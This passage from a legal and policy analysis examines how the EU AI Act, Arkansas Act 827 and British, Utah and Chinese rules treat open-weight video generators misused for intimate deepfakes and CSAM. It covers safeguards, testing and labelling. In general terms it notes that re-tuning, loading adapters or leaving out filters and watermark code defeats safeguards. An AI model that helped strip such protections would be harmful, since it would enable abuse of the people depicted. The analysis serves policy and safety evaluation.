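- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

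How this applies to open-weight models depends largely on what counts as significant modification. Typing a prompt doesn't count, and rewording one or leaving out a separate filter probably doesn't either. Training a new adapter probably does. Loading an adapter someone else trained is harder to classify, because it may change the model a lot even though the user only downloads a file. If regulators treat this as a minor step, developers will have to consider what others are likely to build; otherwise, the ban will miss one of the easiest routes to abuse.

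Developers could also argue that the bans don't cover them because they published only a model. The bans apply to AI "systems", and under the act a model becomes a system only once someone adds parts such as a user interface. But the amendment's preamble discusses open-source releases when it explains which corrective measures are reasonable, so lawmakers evidently expected the bans to apply to some of these releases. The argument is also weaker for the many developers who publish software for running the model.

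The AI Act's ban on using such systems applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting privately and non-professionally. A teenager who makes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) at home would therefore fall under national criminal law, not the AI Act.

### What is a reasonable safeguard?

Arkansas's Act 827 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of "image generation technology" used to make an illegal deepfake if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards in place". The tool must be prompt-based and must have substantially or entirely generated the deepfake.

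It is unclear whether this covers video generators. The criminal offence expressly includes video, and a developer can be sued over technology used to commit that offence, which suggests that lawmakers meant to include video. But the act lists "image" and "video" separately when it defines a deepfake, and the part about lawsuits mentions only "image generation technology", which it does not define. The broader reading seems more likely, since otherwise victims of fake videos would lack a remedy that victims of fake photographs have.

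The act doesn't define "reasonable safeguards" either. A court could borrow a formula that American judges sometimes use for negligence, under which a person should take a precaution if:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. If a precaution prevents only part of the harm, it is fair to compare its burden with only that part.

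Suppose an unprotected model would lead to 1,000 abusive clips, 600 made by people who use it as released and 400 by people who load an adapter. A fine-tuned safeguard that blocks 80% of the first group's clips and none of the second's would prevent 480. Such a safeguard would be worth requiring if it cost little, even though anyone could undo it. Ye and colleagues' fine-tuning took only hours on one graphics card, so a developer would struggle to argue that doing nothing was reasonable.

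It is harder to say whether such a safeguard would be enough. The developer could point out that the safeguard was in place at release and the user removed it. The attorney general could reply that the developer knew from published research that ordinary re-tuning can weaken such safeguards, so it should also have filtered the training data. A court would need evidence of what each measure prevents, including tests run after re-tuning. It would also have to decide whether a heavily re-tuned model is still the original developer's technology.

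Other laws give courts and regulators more guidance:

| Law | Standard | Likely difficulty for an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 827 | "Reasonable safeguards in place" | The act doesn't specify when to judge them |
| UK section 99 | The accused must prove "all reasonable steps" | A prosecutor could name a step the developer skipped |
| EU AI Act | State-of-the-art measures that demonstrably reduce the risk | Most published tests of concept removal start from text, not photographs |
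| Utah draft | Industry standards, regular updates, technical measures, checks for circumvention | A developer can't update or monitor downloaded copies |

The British defence matters to a general developer only if a reasonable person would think its model was supplied for making fake intimate images, which is unlikely for an ordinary video generator. The EU standard is the most useful of the four because it accounts for both how a developer releases a system and foreseeable attempts to get around its safeguards. But there is little official advice on applying it. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank notes.

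Act 827 also lets injured people sue developers directly, and this part doesn't mention safeguards. Read literally, it could make a developer liable for misuse that it had done everything possible to prevent. That would discourage open releases without giving developers a reason to improve their safeguards.

### Testing without breaking the law

A developer can't easily show that a model is unable to produce CSAM, because if the safeguard failed, the test would produce illegal material. This is one reason to use harmless stand-ins, such as the child wearing glasses in Creţu and colleagues' experiment. But testing with a stand-in doesn't directly show how the model would respond to the real request.

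Britain's Crime and Policing Act now lets ministers authorise chosen organisations to possess CSAM generators for purposes such as testing, a change announced in November 2025 in DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Researchers without that permission still risk prosecution. In the EU, the preamble to the new ban accepts red-teaming to check compliance, but only where national law provides a defence.

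Arkansas protects good-faith AI safety evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*. However, the Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1877* (2025) defines adversarial testing as work done "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer", so an independent researcher who downloads Wan and tests it without Alibaba's involvement might not be protected. This definition is poorly suited to open models, whose main advantage for safety research is that outsiders can test them without the developer's permission. A state exemption also doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

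A better rule would license qualified testers whether or not the developer cooperates, and require them to handle any illegal material securely and delete it promptly. Testing for adult nudity is much simpler because researchers can use fictional people or consenting adults.

### Labels and watermarks

Labelling laws mainly target deception. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic video in a form that software can detect, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. These duties began on 2 August 2026 for newly launched systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For older systems, the marking duty applies from 2 December 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). MiniMax published H3's weights on 3 August, so H3 may have had no grace period if the release counts as launching a system in the EU.

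China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require services offered to the public in mainland China to put a visible label on generated video and to record its origin in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check uploads for that metadata. A service may supply a clip without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep records for at least six months. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so.

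These rules bind MiniMax when it generates clips for the Chinese public, but they don't result in a label on a clip that somebody makes abroad with a downloaded copy of H3. Chinese law therefore affects the company's hosted service far more than the open model most people outside China would use.

Whether a label survives depends on who controls the software. A hosted service can label every clip, though people may later crop the label out or lose the metadata when they convert the file. With an open-weight model, the program that adds the label is usually separate from the generator, so users can leave it out, just as they can leave out a prompt filter. A developer could instead train the decoder to hide a watermark in each frame, which would be harder to avoid, but users could still replace or re-tune the decoder.

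Labels are still useful when people have no reason to remove them. A news outlet can identify an honest film-maker's clip, and a platform can warn viewers automatically. But the hoax videos of giant waves circulated as real even though earlier copies had AI labels. If most honest clips carry labels, viewers may also trust an unlabelled fake more readily. And a label does little for a victim of NCII, who suffers harm even when every viewer knows the video is fake.

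### Foreign developers and downloaded copies

The AI Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based (see the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Alibaba and other large companies have a reason to comply if they want European customers, but an anonymous person who uploads an adapter from another country has much less. Britain's offences extend to acts abroad by UK nationals and British companies, but that extension doesn't cover a Chinese company that publishes weights from China.

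A fine may persuade a developer to protect its next model, and an order may remove the old one from a hosting site, but no court can recall the copies that people already have. Regulators therefore depend heavily on the few large sites that distribute models. Those sites have offices, customers and payment providers that a government can reach.

### Which users would each rule stop?

| Rule | Most likely to stop | Likely to miss | Cost to lawful users |
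|---|---|---|---|
| Crime of making or sharing NCII | People who fear identification | Anonymous offenders and people who keep clips offline | Small, if consent is a defence |
| Removal within 48 hours | The spread of known clips on public platforms | New clips and private channels | Some mistaken removals |
| Ban on tools made for abuse | People who publish or sell adapters | People who train their own in private | Some risk for makers of consensual adult tools |
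| Removal of models by hosting sites | People who rely on ready-made tools | People who already have copies | Mistaken removal of legitimate models |
| Safeguards by developers | People who use a model as released | People who re-tune it or load an adapter | Worse results near the removed concept, and perhaps fewer open releases |
| Labels | Accidental deception | People who remove labels | Visible marks and extra work |

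The rules on abusive tools and hosting sites seem to prevent the most harm for the burden they impose. One person can train an adapter that thousands use, so stopping its distribution affects many potential offenders. Film-makers lose nothing when an undressing tool is removed. However, these rules depend on accurate moderation.

Requiring developers to add safeguards burdens lawful users more, especially if a company responds by not publishing its weights. Lawmakers could limit that burden by requiring specific, affordable steps, such as filtering explicit material out of training data and testing each model before and after re-tuning. Small laboratories would then know what they had to do, and courts wouldn't have to decide years later what had been reasonable at release.
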